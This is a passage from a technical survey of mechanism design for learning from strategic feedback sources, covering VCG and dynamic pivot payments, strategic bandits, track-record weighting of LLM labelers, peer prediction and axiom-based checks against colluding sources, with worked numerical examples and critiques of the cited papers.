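Kleine Buening and colleagues' median had the same dependence on the number of comparisons. Payments remove the other source of loss, the gap between the median and the average, so with honest answers the total cost does approach the minimum. The guarantee also covers more kinds of lying, because a household may choose each answer freely, including in response to earlier questions. But this order of growth leaves out constant factors, which made the median's requirements so large.

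Landolt and colleagues simulated households that overstated or understated their costs in their answers. After 1,000 questions, a household could gain up to 0.22 by misreporting if the operator paid each household its estimated cost. Under VCG, the largest gain in any run was 0.03. With fewer questions, households could gain more by misreporting.

Comparisons don't measure costs in dollars, however, and Landolt and colleagues assume that the operator knows how the consistency of each household's answers relates to dollars. Suppose a household is more hesitant than the operator thinks, and its estimated costs are half their true size. The operator will ask too much of it and may pay it less than its trouble is worth. The household could then gain by answering as if its costs were twice as high. The operator could check the scale by attaching different payments to the two options, since a household's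 choices would then show how much money makes up for a given inconvenience. The simulated households answered exactly according to the formula, so this problem couldn't arise.

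## When sources report while the learner is still learning

In most of the schemes described so far, the sources finish reporting before the learner settles on a policy. Cobot's users instead rewarded and punished it while it ran, and their feedback affected what it did next. In such a system, a false report changes what the learner tries, and so what it can find out later.

Suppose the learner in the running example spends one week on a formal tone and one on a casual tone, then permanently drops the one with the lower total. If C reports −4 for the formal week instead of −1, the formal tone scores −2 and the casual tone −1, so the learner drops the formal tone. C can then report honestly and still get the tone it wants every week. The learner collects no more reports on the formal tone, so it has nothing to check the lie against. A source's best report in any week also depends on what happened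 before, so its strategy is now a plan for every possible history instead of a single report.

### Charging for later losses

VCG payments can handle decisions made in sequence, but only if the charges include later losses. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork. If it goes left, one source gets 5 at once and nobody gets anything afterwards. If it goes right, a second source gets nothing at once but 3 on each of the next two steps. Going right is better, by 6 to 5, but a learner that applied VCG separately to each step's immediate rewards would go left. The second source could prevent this by falsely claiming an immediate reward of 5.01 for going right, and it would gain by doing so because it would pay 5 and collect 6.

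Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki's dynamic pivot mechanism, published in 2010, removes the reason for this lie. Let $V_{-i}(s)$ be the highest total reward that the sources other than $i$ can expect from state $s$ onwards, according to their reports. If the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and moves to state $s'$, source $i$ pays

$$p_i(s,a) = V_{-i}(s) - \Big[\hat r_{-i}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,V_{-i}(s')\Big],$$

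where $\hat r_{-i}(s,a)$ is the others' total reported reward for this step. (If later rewards are discounted, the discount also multiplies the last term.) The first term is what the others could expect if the learner ignored source $i$ from now on. The bracket is what they can expect if it takes action $a$ and ignores source $i$ only afterwards. At the fork, the learner now goes right. The second source pays 5 there and nothing later, so it ends up with 1 without having to lie.

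To calculate this charge, the learner has to know how its actions change the state. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism meets VCG*, use a version that collects one payment per episode (a run with a fixed number of steps). Source $i$ pays

$$p_i = V_{-i}(s_0) - \hat J_{-i}(\pi),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\hat J_{-i}(\pi)$ is the others' total reported return under the chosen policy. This equals the expected sum of the step charges. It is also the ordinary VCG payment, applied to a policy for the whole episode. If all sources report their reward functions in advance, the usual proof makes honesty a dominant strategy.

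Honesty is no longer dominant if reports arrive step by step, because one source's later reports can depend on another's earlier ones. Suppose C will claim −100 on tone tomorrow unless A understates its interest in politics today. A will lose on politics anyway, so it does better to comply. Carrying out the threat would leave C worse off, but a dominant strategy has to be best whatever the other sources do, even if they act against their own interests. Bergemann and Välimäki guarantee only that honesty is best in every period as long as the others are honest.

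### Learning what to charge

When the rewards and transition probabilities are unknown, the learner has to estimate the charges from experience. Charging A requires estimating how well B and C would do under the policy the learner would choose without A. The learner never follows that policy while A takes part, and an ordinary reinforcement learner that explores only promising policies may collect little data on it.

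Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, therefore have the learner begin by exploring without regard to rewards. The sources report their rewards after each action, and the process runs for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps:

1. In the first $K = T^{2/3}$ episodes, go wherever the estimates are least certain. Record the reported rewards, but don't use them to choose actions, and charge nobody.
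2. Find the policy with the highest estimated total reward, giving uncertain actions the benefit of the doubt.
3. For each source, estimate the best total the others could get without it and the total they get under the chosen policy. The difference is the source's payment.
4. Follow the policy for one episode, collect the payments, and return to step 2. The learner may add the new episode to its data or keep using only the data from step 1.

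A lie told during step 1 enters the data, so it can affect the policy and the liar's payment in every later episode, even though it can't change which states the learner visits during step 1.

The length of the first step balances the reward lost in its $K$ episodes of exploration against the loss from estimation errors afterwards, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. With a million episodes, the learner explores for 10,000. Ignoring constants, it loses about 10,000 in reward while exploring and about 0.01 per episode afterwards, which also adds up to about 10,000. Over $T$ episodes, the total loss is of order $T^{2/3}$.

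Lyu and colleagues call a mechanism asymptotically truthful if the total that a source can gain by lying over $T$ episodes grows more slowly than $T$, even when other sources lie. The average gain per episode then shrinks towards zero. They put the total gain at order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the learner uses only the data from step 1, this follows almost directly from the VCG proof. A lie changes nothing in that data except the liar's own rewards, so only estimation errors can make it pay. (The published proof takes a longer route and leaves one term bounded only by the gap between the source's favourite policy and the chosen one, which more data need not reduce.)

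If everyone is honest, the welfare regret, meaning the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes, is at most of order

$$\big(nH + d^{3/2}H^3\big)\,T^{2/3}$$

with $n$ sources and $d$ features. (The theorem prints the exponent of $d$ as 2/3, but the proof gives 3/2.) The result assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and that a liar reports according to some false reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning under similar assumptions has a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Lyu and colleagues prove that the difference is unavoidable, because no algorithm can keep the losses in welfare, the sources' payoffs and the learner's revenue all below order $T^{2/3}$.

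These bounds are informative only for very long runs. With ten features and ten steps per episode, $d^{3/2}H^3$ is about 32,000. After a million episodes, the bound still allows an average loss of about 300 per episode, although three sources that each get at most 1 per step can't get more than 30 in total.

### Learning from records, and who pays for errors

In *Pessimism meets VCG*, Lyu and colleagues consider a learner that can't explore and has only $K$ recorded episodes, with the rewards the sources reported at the time. It trains a policy on them pessimistically, as the median algorithm did, and estimates the payments as before. A lie can change the recorded rewards but not which states the records contain.

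With good enough data, a source can gain at most on the order of $K^{-1/3}$ per episode by lying, where $K$ is the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes. The learner's function class (the set of functions it can fit) must be able to approximate the value of every policy under the reported rewards. The data must also cover the relevant policies, and the bound grows as those policies differ more from what the data contain.

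Estimation errors can give a source a reason to lie in two ways. First, the learner may choose the wrong policy, and, as with any VCG payment, a source can gain from a lie that corrects the mistake. Second, the payment itself may be wrong. If the learner overestimates by 0.2 how well the other sources would do under some policy, a source pays 0.2 too little when the learner picks that policy, so it may gain by lying to get that policy chosen.

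The learner can remove the second opportunity by using a low estimate of what the others get under the chosen policy, so that it overcharges for policies with little data. Lyu and colleagues can then bound the gain from lying without needing the data to cover the policy that a lie would lead to, whereas a high estimate would require that coverage.

Either the learner or the sources must bear the cost of uncertainty. A source's payment rises if the learner uses a low estimate of the other sources' return under the chosen policy and a high estimate of what they could get without that source. This favours the learner, while the opposite choice favours the sources. Lyu and colleagues suggest that whoever provides a public good should bear the cost, whereas a profit-maximising company would pass it on.

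Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, try to avoid leaving even a small incentive to lie while the learner is learning. A badly designed mechanism can encourage lies from the start, which then corrupt the data it learns from. In their main example, the sources are people paid to label images. The learner at first knows little about how the labelers' observations are related, so it offers payments that make honesty worthwhile under every relationship that is still plausible. It reduces the payments as its estimates improve. With high probability, each labeler does best by working honestly if the others do. The regret is of order $N\sqrt{T}$ for $N$ labelers and $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Han and colleagues prove that no such mechanism can do better. But they assume that labelers care only about the current round's payment, which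 rules out lying now to earn more later.

### When the options report their own rewards

Sometimes the sources are the options the learner chooses between. A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem with one state, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies a bandit in which the chosen arm receives a reward between 0 and 1, gives the learner the amount it reports, and keeps the rest. Reporting is "debt-free", meaning that an arm can't report more than it received, so an e-commerce platform, for example, could hide sales but not report ones that never happened.

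Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2019 that if the learner uses an ordinary bandit algorithm, which aims for the highest average reward, the arms have an equilibrium in which the learner receives almost nothing per round. They also proved that no mechanism can guarantee the learner more than the second-highest average, because the best arm only has to hand over slightly more than the second-best arm could.

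Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore measure regret against the second-highest average, and count any bonuses the learner pays as losses. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. Give the arms equal turns. Drop an arm once its average report is at least $2\sqrt{2\log T/n}$ below the leader's, where $n$ is the number of turns each remaining arm has had and $T$ is the total number of rounds.
2. Give all remaining rounds to the last arm left. If its average report falls clearly below the runner-up's average from step 1, stop and withhold its bonus.
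3. Pay bonuses at the end. The winner receives the difference between its average report and the runner-up's, multiplied by its number of turns. Every other arm receives $16\log T/g$, where $g$ is the gap between its average report and the leader's just before it was dropped. Each arm also gets one of its reports refunded.

### Three arms

For simplicity, suppose three arms earn exactly 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 every time, and there are $T = 100{,}000$ rounds, so $\log T$ is about 11.5. If the arms are honest, the learner drops arm 3 after 369 turns and arm 2 after 2,303. The calculations here use the paper's formulas but do not appear in it.

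| Arm | Reward per turn | Turns | Total handed over | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 97,328 | 77,862 | 19,466 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2,303 | 1,382 | 922 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 369 | 111 | 369 |
| All | – | 100,000 | 79,355 | 20,757 |

After paying the bonuses, the learner has 58,598, or about 0.59 per round. The benchmark is 60,000, so the regret is about 1,400. The learner finds the best arm and receives all its rewards, but has to return nearly everything above 0.6 per round as bonuses.

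Arm 2 would lose by keeping some of its rewards. If it keeps 0.1 per turn, the learner drops it after 1,024 turns. It has then kept 102 and receives a bonus of about 614, for a total of 717 instead of 922. More generally, an arm that keeps $x$ per turn and is still dropped ends up with about

$$\frac{8\log T}{(g+x)^2}\,x + \frac{16\log T}{g+x},$$

where $g$ is now the gap under honest reporting. The first term is what it keeps over all its turns, and the second is its bonus. The total falls as $x$ rises. This is why the learner drops arms as it goes instead of exploring for a fixed period. The more an arm keeps, the sooner it is dropped, so a smaller bonus is enough to make honesty worthwhile.

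Arm 1 gains nothing by keeping small amounts after the other arms have gone, because its bonus falls by whatever it keeps. If it keeps everything, the learner stops after 36 rounds, when Arm 1 has kept about 29, and Arm 1 loses a bonus of over 19,000.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues state a stronger result, that honest reporting is best for every arm after any history, whatever the other arms do. The formula for the bonuses doesn't support this. The proof compares honesty only with lies that leave an arm's role unchanged, but arm 1 can also take second place by lying. Suppose arm 1 reports 0.599 every time. The learner can't tell it apart from arm 2 in 100,000 rounds, so it drops neither. Arm 1 finishes 0.001 behind arm 2, and dividing by that gap gives it a bonus of about 184,000, more than twice what all the arms together could have earned.

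A cap on the runner-up's bonus would help. If the learner replaced any gap too small to detect with the smallest detectable one, about 0.043, the bonus could be at most about 4,300. Arm 1 would then get about 14,200 in second place, less than it gets by reporting honestly. But if the top two arms earned 0.61 and 0.6, the better one would still prefer to come second. In practice, that arm would have to guess how low to report, because arms see which arm the learner picks but not what the others report.

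With honest arms, Ben Yahmed and colleagues bound the regret by an amount of order

$$\sum_{k\ge 2}\frac{\log T}{\mu_1-\mu_k} + \sum_{k\ge 3}\frac{\log T}{\mu_2-\mu_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the $k$-th highest average reward. The first sum reflects the cost of finding the best arm, and the second the cost of estimating the runner-up's average, which sets the winner's bonus. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap and the number of arms is fixed, this is of order $\log T/\Delta$. In the example, ten times as many rounds would raise the regret only from about 1,400 to 1,700.

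The first bound becomes useless as the gaps approach zero. A worst-case bound covers that case. It is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ for $K$ arms, or $\sqrt{T\log T}$ if $K$ is fixed, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for Braverman and colleagues' mechanism under debt-free reporting. This is possible because, although nearly equal arms take a long time to tell apart, choosing the wrong one loses little reward. This bound also needs the cap. Without it, two honest arms that always earned 0.6 and 0.599 would cost the learner the same bonus of 184,000. With it, the bonus is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

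The cap doesn't prevent arms from colluding to misreport. When arm 2 reports 0.5 instead of 0.6, it loses about 205, but arm 1's bonus rises by about 10,100. Arm 1 could cover arm 2's loss many times over, and the learner's net income would fall from 58,598 to about 48,900.

### Checking claims against results

Other arms want only to be chosen as often as possible, so they have no reason to hold back rewards, but they may exaggerate how good they are. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of restaurants on a delivery platform. A restaurant can misdescribe its menu to appear higher in the search results, but the description doesn't change how much customers enjoy the food.

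In each round of their model, a customer arrives and each arm reports its features. The learner predicts a reward from the features, allows for uncertainty, and chooses the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The reward it then observes depends on the arm's true features. COBRA uses no payments. Its only penalty is to exclude an arm permanently if it fails a test:

1. Fit a model of how features affect rewards, using only the other arms' data.
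2. Use this model to make a low estimate of the total reward that the arm's reported features should have produced.
3. Make a high estimate of the total that its true features should have produced, using the rewards observed when the learner chose it.
4. Exclude the arm if the first estimate is higher than the second.

Leaving out an arm's own data keeps the arm from distorting the model used to judge it. Suppose data from the other restaurants imply that one with the reported features should earn 0.70 per order, give or take 0.03, but this one averages 0.50. Suppose also that individual rewards vary with a noise scale of 1 and the learner accepts a 1% chance of error in step 3. After 100 orders, the low estimate of total reward, based on the reported features, is 67, and the high estimate, based on the restaurant's actual rewards, is about 80, so the restaurant stays. After 400 orders, the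 estimates are 268 and about 261, and the learner excludes it. Until then, the restaurant gets orders it would not have received if it had reported honestly.

Those extra orders are why honesty is only an approximate Nash equilibrium. Verma and colleagues prove that when the other arms are honest, an arm can gain at most about $d\sqrt{T}$ extra selections by lying, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten features, that is 10% of all selections over 10,000 rounds and 1% over a million. If all the arms are honest, the regret is also of order $d\sqrt{T}$, this time measured against always choosing the best arm.

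The regret bound for every exact Nash equilibrium, including those in which arms lie, is of order $d\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{NT}$ with $N$ arms. It assumes that the learner's optimistic estimates stay high enough even when the data contain false features. If every restaurant overstates all its features by 20%, the fitted effect of each feature ends up a sixth too low, and the assumption fails once the allowance for uncertainty becomes small. The test also stops detecting the exaggeration, although exaggerating equally needn't change which restaurant ranks highest.

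Rivals' understatement is more dangerous for an honest arm than their exaggeration. If all its rivals understate their features by 20%, the learner overestimates the effect of each feature by 25%. The honest arm then seems to earn too little for its features, and the learner may exclude it. Verma and colleagues rule this out by assuming that arms only exaggerate and don't collude. They describe detecting both exaggeration and understatement as an open problem.

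In tests on artificial data, where arms typically overstated their features by 10–20%, COBRA had lower regret than two standard bandit algorithms and an earlier method designed for strategic arms. The simulated arms exaggerated by random amounts instead of choosing the misreports that would benefit them most, so the results show how well COBRA handles random exaggeration but not how much a strategic arm could gain.

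## Weighting sources by track record or by agreement with others

COBRA can catch an exaggerating restaurant because the learner sees how much customers enjoyed the food. But nothing the learner could observe would show that A is wrong to want more politics. Sources may disagree because they know different things or because they want different things, and a track record helps only with differences in knowledge. The learner can check two labelers' predictions about which of two replies customers will prefer, but it has no outcome to check against when the labelers say which reply they like better themselves.

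### Scoring labelers against later facts

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study labelers who make predictions. Training runs for $T$ rounds, perhaps one a week:

1. Each of $N$ labelers sees a batch of prompts with two replies apiece. For each pair, labeler $i$ reports a probability $\hat p_i$ that the first reply is better.
2. The learner averages the reports, using a weight $w_i$ for each labeler, and fine-tunes a language model on the result.
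3. Customers use the model, and their experience reveals the outcome $p$, which is 1 if the first reply was better and 0 if the second was.
4. The learner updates every weight. All weights start at 1.

The update is

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\Big(1 - \alpha \cdot \text{average of } (\hat p_i - p)^2 \text{ over the batch}\Big),$$

where the step size $\alpha$ controls how fast inaccurate labelers lose weight. Each labeler wants the sum of its weights over all rounds to be as large as possible. The learner wants low regret, which here means the total squared error of its weighted average minus that of the best single labeler.

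With fixed, equal weights, regret can grow in proportion to $T$. Suppose one of five labelers is always certain and right, while the other four always give the opposite answer. A plain average puts a probability of 0.2 on the right answer, for a squared error of 0.64 in every round. The best labeler's error is zero, so regret over 100 rounds is 64. With the new weights and a step size of 0.12, the four wrong labelers lose 12% of their weight each round. The right one holds 99% of the total after 50 rounds, and regret over 100 rounds is about 6.7. This example, a numerical version of Hao and Duan's proof, is a worst case for averaging. If labelers make independent errors, a plain average can beat every one of them, which makes its regret negative.

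### Why these weights reward honesty

Suppose a labeler believes that the first reply is better with probability $q$ and reports $r$. Its expected squared error is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $r = q$. The new weight falls in proportion to the squared error, so an honest report also gives the highest expected weight. Later updates multiply this weight, so a lie now would lower the labeler's expected weight in every later round too. (This step assumes that the outcome doesn't affect how well the labeler expects to predict in later rounds.)

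Many other ways of scoring accuracy encourage lies. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give an example in which the outcome is 0 or 1, and a worker gets a weight of 1 if their report is within 0.2 of it, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the outcome has a 0.6 probability of being 1 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting honestly. Reporting 0.8 instead doubles the expected weight to 0.6. Both papers cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence.

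Labelers in the model care about their weight, but their influence depends on their share of the total. The report that maximizes a labeler's expected weight may not maximize its expected share, because the other labelers' weights also depend on the outcome. Suppose each labeler answers one prompt per round, and there are many others who all report 0.9. If they turn out to be wrong, their weights fall, and each unit of weight gives its owner a larger share. With a step size of 0.12, a labeler that believes 0.7 therefore maximizes its expected share by reporting about 0.68. Rupert Freeman and colleagues removed this incentive in 2020 with a rule that updates the shares directly, by comparing each forecaster's error with the weighted average error. Their guarantee of honesty covers forecasters who look one round ahead.

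### The √T bound

Hao and Duan bound the regret by tracking the sum of all the weights. This sum is never smaller than the best labeler's weight, which falls slowly if that labeler makes small errors. When the learner's average is badly wrong, labelers with much of the total weight must also have been wrong, so the sum falls quickly. The learner therefore can't be badly wrong much more often than the best labeler. The proof gives

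$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\alpha} + \frac{9\alpha T}{8}.$$

The first term is large when the step size is too small, because the learner is slow to find the best labeler, and the second is large when the step size is too large, because the learner adjusts too much to individual outcomes. Setting $\alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$ balances the two and limits regret to $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, so average regret per round approaches zero as $T$ grows.

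For five labelers and 100 rounds, the regret bound is 27, or 0.27 per round. A learner that always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 per round, so the bound is too loose to be useful after 100 rounds. It falls to 0.027 per round after 10,000 rounds, but that would take 192 years at one round per week. Larger batches don't improve the bound, although actual regret can be far below it, as in the example with one reliable labeler.

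### Traffic reports and radio channels

Hao and Duan (2026) apply the same weights to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is idle. A navigation company could compare drivers' reports with later data from road sensors.

If the sensors themselves err with probability $\varepsilon$, a worker's best report moves by at most $\varepsilon$, and the limit on average regret rises by $2\varepsilon$. For example, if the sensors err 10% of the time, a worker who is 90% sure that a road is congested should report 82%, the probability that the sensors will show congestion.

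Hao and Duan also prove that a more accurate newcomer eventually overtakes an established worker. They describe this as quick, but their formula allows long delays. With five workers and a step size chosen for 500 rounds, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of the established worker's weight, and whose squared error is 0.1 lower, may need about 430 rounds to overtake them.

A second mechanism collects a report from only one worker per round, chosen at random with probability proportional to the worker's weight. It keeps every weight above a minimum, so a worker who did badly at first still gets chances to report. Its regret is also of order $\sqrt{T}$.

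In simulations with five workers, the most accurate worker held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds when all five reported each round. When only one reported per round, that worker held nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. This was an easy test, because the best worker's reports were within 0.1 of the truth, while the second-best worker's were off by about 0.5.

The simulations also compare the weights with Hedge, a standard method that multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{error}}$. This weight isn't linear in the squared error, so workers gain by exaggerating their confidence. With $\eta = 1$ and one prompt per round, a worker who believes 0.7 does best to report 0.81. But the simulations use a much smaller $\eta$ and average the error over 20 prompts, so with 50 workers and 500 rounds, the best report would be about 0.7004. Such a small exaggeration can't explain why Hedge's average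 regret failed to fall as the number of rounds grew. Hao and Duan don't say how the simulated workers misreported.

Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to judge whether radio channels were busy. The data came from about 500,000 real WiFi transmissions, and the "workers" were radio receivers with different error rates. Over 20 rounds, the new weights achieved the highest "win-rate" of six methods, including the median. The win-rate is the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original model gets wrong. It doesn't penalize the fine-tuned model for questions that only the original got right. If the original always answered "idle" and half the channels were busy, a model that always answered "busy" would have a win-rate of 50% without being any more accurate. Receivers also don't choose whether to lie, so the experiment gives no evidence about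 people.

### Sources that care about the policy

Hao and Duan's labelers care only about their weight in the learner's estimate, whereas the sources that Kleine Buening and colleagues study care about the resulting policy. This difference matters because a source can gain influence over the learner and then use it to steer the policy.

Suppose a labeler answers 50 prompts a round and cares about the policy on only one of them. It believes customers prefer the first reply with probability 0.7, but it wants the model to give the second, so it reports 0. With a step size of 0.12, this lie reduces the labeler's weight by about 0.12% in expectation. If the labeler holds a fifth of the total weight, the lie lowers the learner's estimate on that prompt by 0.14. The labeler can repeat the lie every round and keep most of its influence by answering the other 49 prompts honestly. Lying in the last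 round carries no penalty, because no later weight depends on the report.

Hao and Duan's (2024) comparison with other rules also depends on an assumption about what labelers want. They argue that taking the median of the reports is not truthful, because every labeler would move its report to where it expects the others to be. This follows only if a labeler wants its own report to be the median. A labeler that wants the median to be as close as possible to its true view has no reason to lie.

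This is less of a problem in the 2026 paper. Its workers may want payment instead of influence, and someone paid in proportion to their weight may not care what the model outputs about traffic. Personal taste also matters less on questions of fact. But the workers in the paper still have no stake in the policy, whereas a resident who wants less traffic on her street could report congestion there and accept a slightly lower weight.

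The guarantee also covers only workers who maximise their expected total weight, or something that always rises with it. Hao and Duan say the guarantee would be difficult to extend to workers who value each round's weight nonlinearly. One example is a worker who earns nothing in any round where its weight is below some threshold.

### Paying a source for predicting another

When the learner can't check its sources against the truth, it can still compare them with each other. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 method estimates the true answers and the sources' reliability together. It gives more weight to sources whose answers are probably true, and treats an answer as more probable when reliable sources give it.

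Hao and Duan show that weighting workers by their agreement with others can reward conformity. Suppose the learner initially assumes that each worker is right 70% of the time, and four out of five workers say a road is congested. If the fifth agrees, the learner estimates a 99% chance that she is right. If she says the road is clear, it estimates a 7% chance that she is right. To be given more weight, she should say the road is congested even if she can see that it is clear.

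Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays a source for how well its report predicts another source's report. Suppose readers privately judge a chatbot's replies good or bad, and judge 80% of them good. A second reader judges a reply good with probability 0.85 if the first judged it good, and 0.60 if the first judged it bad. The designer and the readers know these numbers.

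Paying a reader for giving the same answer as a second reader would not work. Even if she thinks the reply is bad, she expects an honest second reader to say "good" with probability 0.60, so she is more likely to be paid if she says "good" too.

Peer prediction turns a source's report into a forecast of what a peer will report. If the source says "good", the forecast is that the peer will say "good" with probability 0.85. If the source says "bad", that probability is 0.60. The source's payment is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. If the peer is honest, an honest report maximises the source's expected payment because it produces the forecast the source believes.

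| Peer's behaviour | Her judgment | Payment for saying "good" | Payment for saying "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Good | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Honest | Bad | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Always says "good" | Either | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Always says "bad" | Either | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but so are the uninformative strategies of always saying "good" and always saying "bad". If readers agree to ignore the replies and all say "good", each earns 0.98, compared with an average of 0.85 when everyone is honest.

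Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh removed this advantage in 2013 by using several tasks at once. In a simple version of their idea, a reader gains a point if she and her peer agree about the same reply, and loses a point if her answer about one reply matches her peer's answer about a different one. If everyone always says "good", the gains and losses cancel. Honest readers agree 76% of the time about the same reply and 68% of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.08 points on average. The designer no longer needs to know the probabilities.

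Readers could still coordinate on something easier to judge than quality. If half the replies are long and everyone calls only the long ones good, any two readers always agree about the same reply and agree half the time about different ones. Each then earns 0.5, over six times as much as an honest reader earns.

Peer prediction must also pay readers enough to justify the effort of reading. Under the original scheme, if everyone else is honest, a reader who says "good" without looking scores about 0.84, while one who reads carefully and reports honestly scores 0.85. If a full score is worth \$1, careful reading earns only about one cent more per reply.

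Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan include this choice of effort in their model of annotators who compare pairs of replies (*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*). They define three properties that a good payment scheme should have: "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", "ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility" and "Effort Competitiveness". As the names suggest, these are meant to avoid uninformative equilibria, make honesty an equilibrium and encourage effort. They hope to prove that their proposed scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can satisfy all three, but it is not yet an established solution.

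Peer prediction can work for matters of taste as well as fact, if one person's taste helps predict another's. But the payment a source loses by lying must exceed what it could gain from a different policy. In the example, lying reduces a reader's payment by about 0.06. Under a plain sum, A gained 6 by lying about politics. If payments and returns were in the same unit, the payments would have to be about 100 times larger to deter A.

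### Checking a colluding majority against fixed rules

If most sources collude, comparing sources with each other favours the colluders, and taking a median doesn't help. In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) propose Epistemic Source Alignment, which instead checks sources against a few "axioms" (fixed rules that the designer trusts, such as safety constraints).

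The learner trains on a weighted average of the sources' reported rewards. On a random sample of about 10% of steps, it obtains a reward $z$ from the axioms and multiplies each source's weight by $e^{-\eta|\hat r_i - z|}$, where $\hat r_i$ is source $i$'s reported reward. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The axioms are too sparse to train on, so the learner uses them only to set the weights.

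Ghasemi and Crowley assume that every truthful source is, on average, closer to the axioms than every biased one by at least a margin $\gamma$. The ratio of the weight on biased sources to the weight on truthful ones then shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\eta\gamma}$ with each check. With eight biased sources, two truthful ones, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the ratio falls from 4 to below 0.01 after 12 checks.

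The first test uses a 10-by-10 grid in which a learner should reach a goal worth 20 and avoid lava, which carries a penalty of 50. The grid also has a "candy" square worth nothing. The biased sources, 80% of the total, report a reward of 10 for the candy and a penalty of only 1 for lava. Learners that used the mean or median of the reports pursued the candy. A learner given the true lava penalty as an axiom came to ignore the majority and recovered the safe policy.

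The axiom covered lava but not candy, so it exposed the biased sources only because they lied about both. A source that reported lava honestly and lied only about candy would have passed every check. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that strategic sources must limit their bias to keep their influence, but the proof assumes that the axioms give an unbiased estimate of the true reward, and an axiom about lava gives no such estimate for candy.

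In the second test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop even though eight of its ten sources penalised movement. The learner that averaged their rewards learned to stand still. In the listed settings, the checks use the true reward, but another passage describes a check on whether the robot makes progress. If the settings are right, the learner saw the true reward on about 5,000 of its 50,000 steps and could have trained on it directly.

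A third test, with ten actions and a single state, varied the share of biased sources. The Dawid–Skene method did very well when 20% were biased but failed at 60%, while the axioms still worked at 80%. When every source was biased, neither method worked. Ghasemi and Crowley say the sources' weights then all fall towards zero, so the learner acts more or less at random. But the learner rescales the weights to sum to 1, so the sources that violate the axioms least would still have the most influence.

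They say the main limitation is that axioms must be written by hand. A more basic limitation is that the method assumes a single true reward function and treats any systematic departure from it as bias. In the running example, B and C form a majority against politics and A disagrees, but all three may be reporting their preferences honestly. An axiom could settle the dispute only if the designer had already decided whose preference should count.

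### Labelers with no settled preference

These schemes assume that a source has a belief or preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence against this in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two wordings of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

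Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Among 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had scored identical replies at least 15 points apart, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 reflected no real preference and another 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot.

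A designer could give consistent annotators more weight, but besides changing the amount of noise, this would favour people who see more harm. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, so removing the most inconsistent ones flipped nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the resulting reward models. They also found no demographic or psychological traits that could be used to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

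Annotators who knew that consistency earned them weight could answer 50 every time. Weighting by track record at least rewards uncertainty when it is warranted. Under Hao and Duan's weights, a labeler who has no idea which reply is better can report 0.5 and expect a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing 0 or 1 at random. A labeler forced to choose between two replies cannot express that uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which the distribution of answers changed dramatically once people could say "I don't know".

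## Learning from what sources do instead of what they say

A source can send most of the reports considered so far at no loss to itself, unless the designer attaches a payment or a penalty. A learner can instead watch how sources behave when they experience the results of their choices. Someone who wants a formal assistant can easily claim to want a casual one, but to show that preference in her behavior, she has to use a casual assistant for a while.

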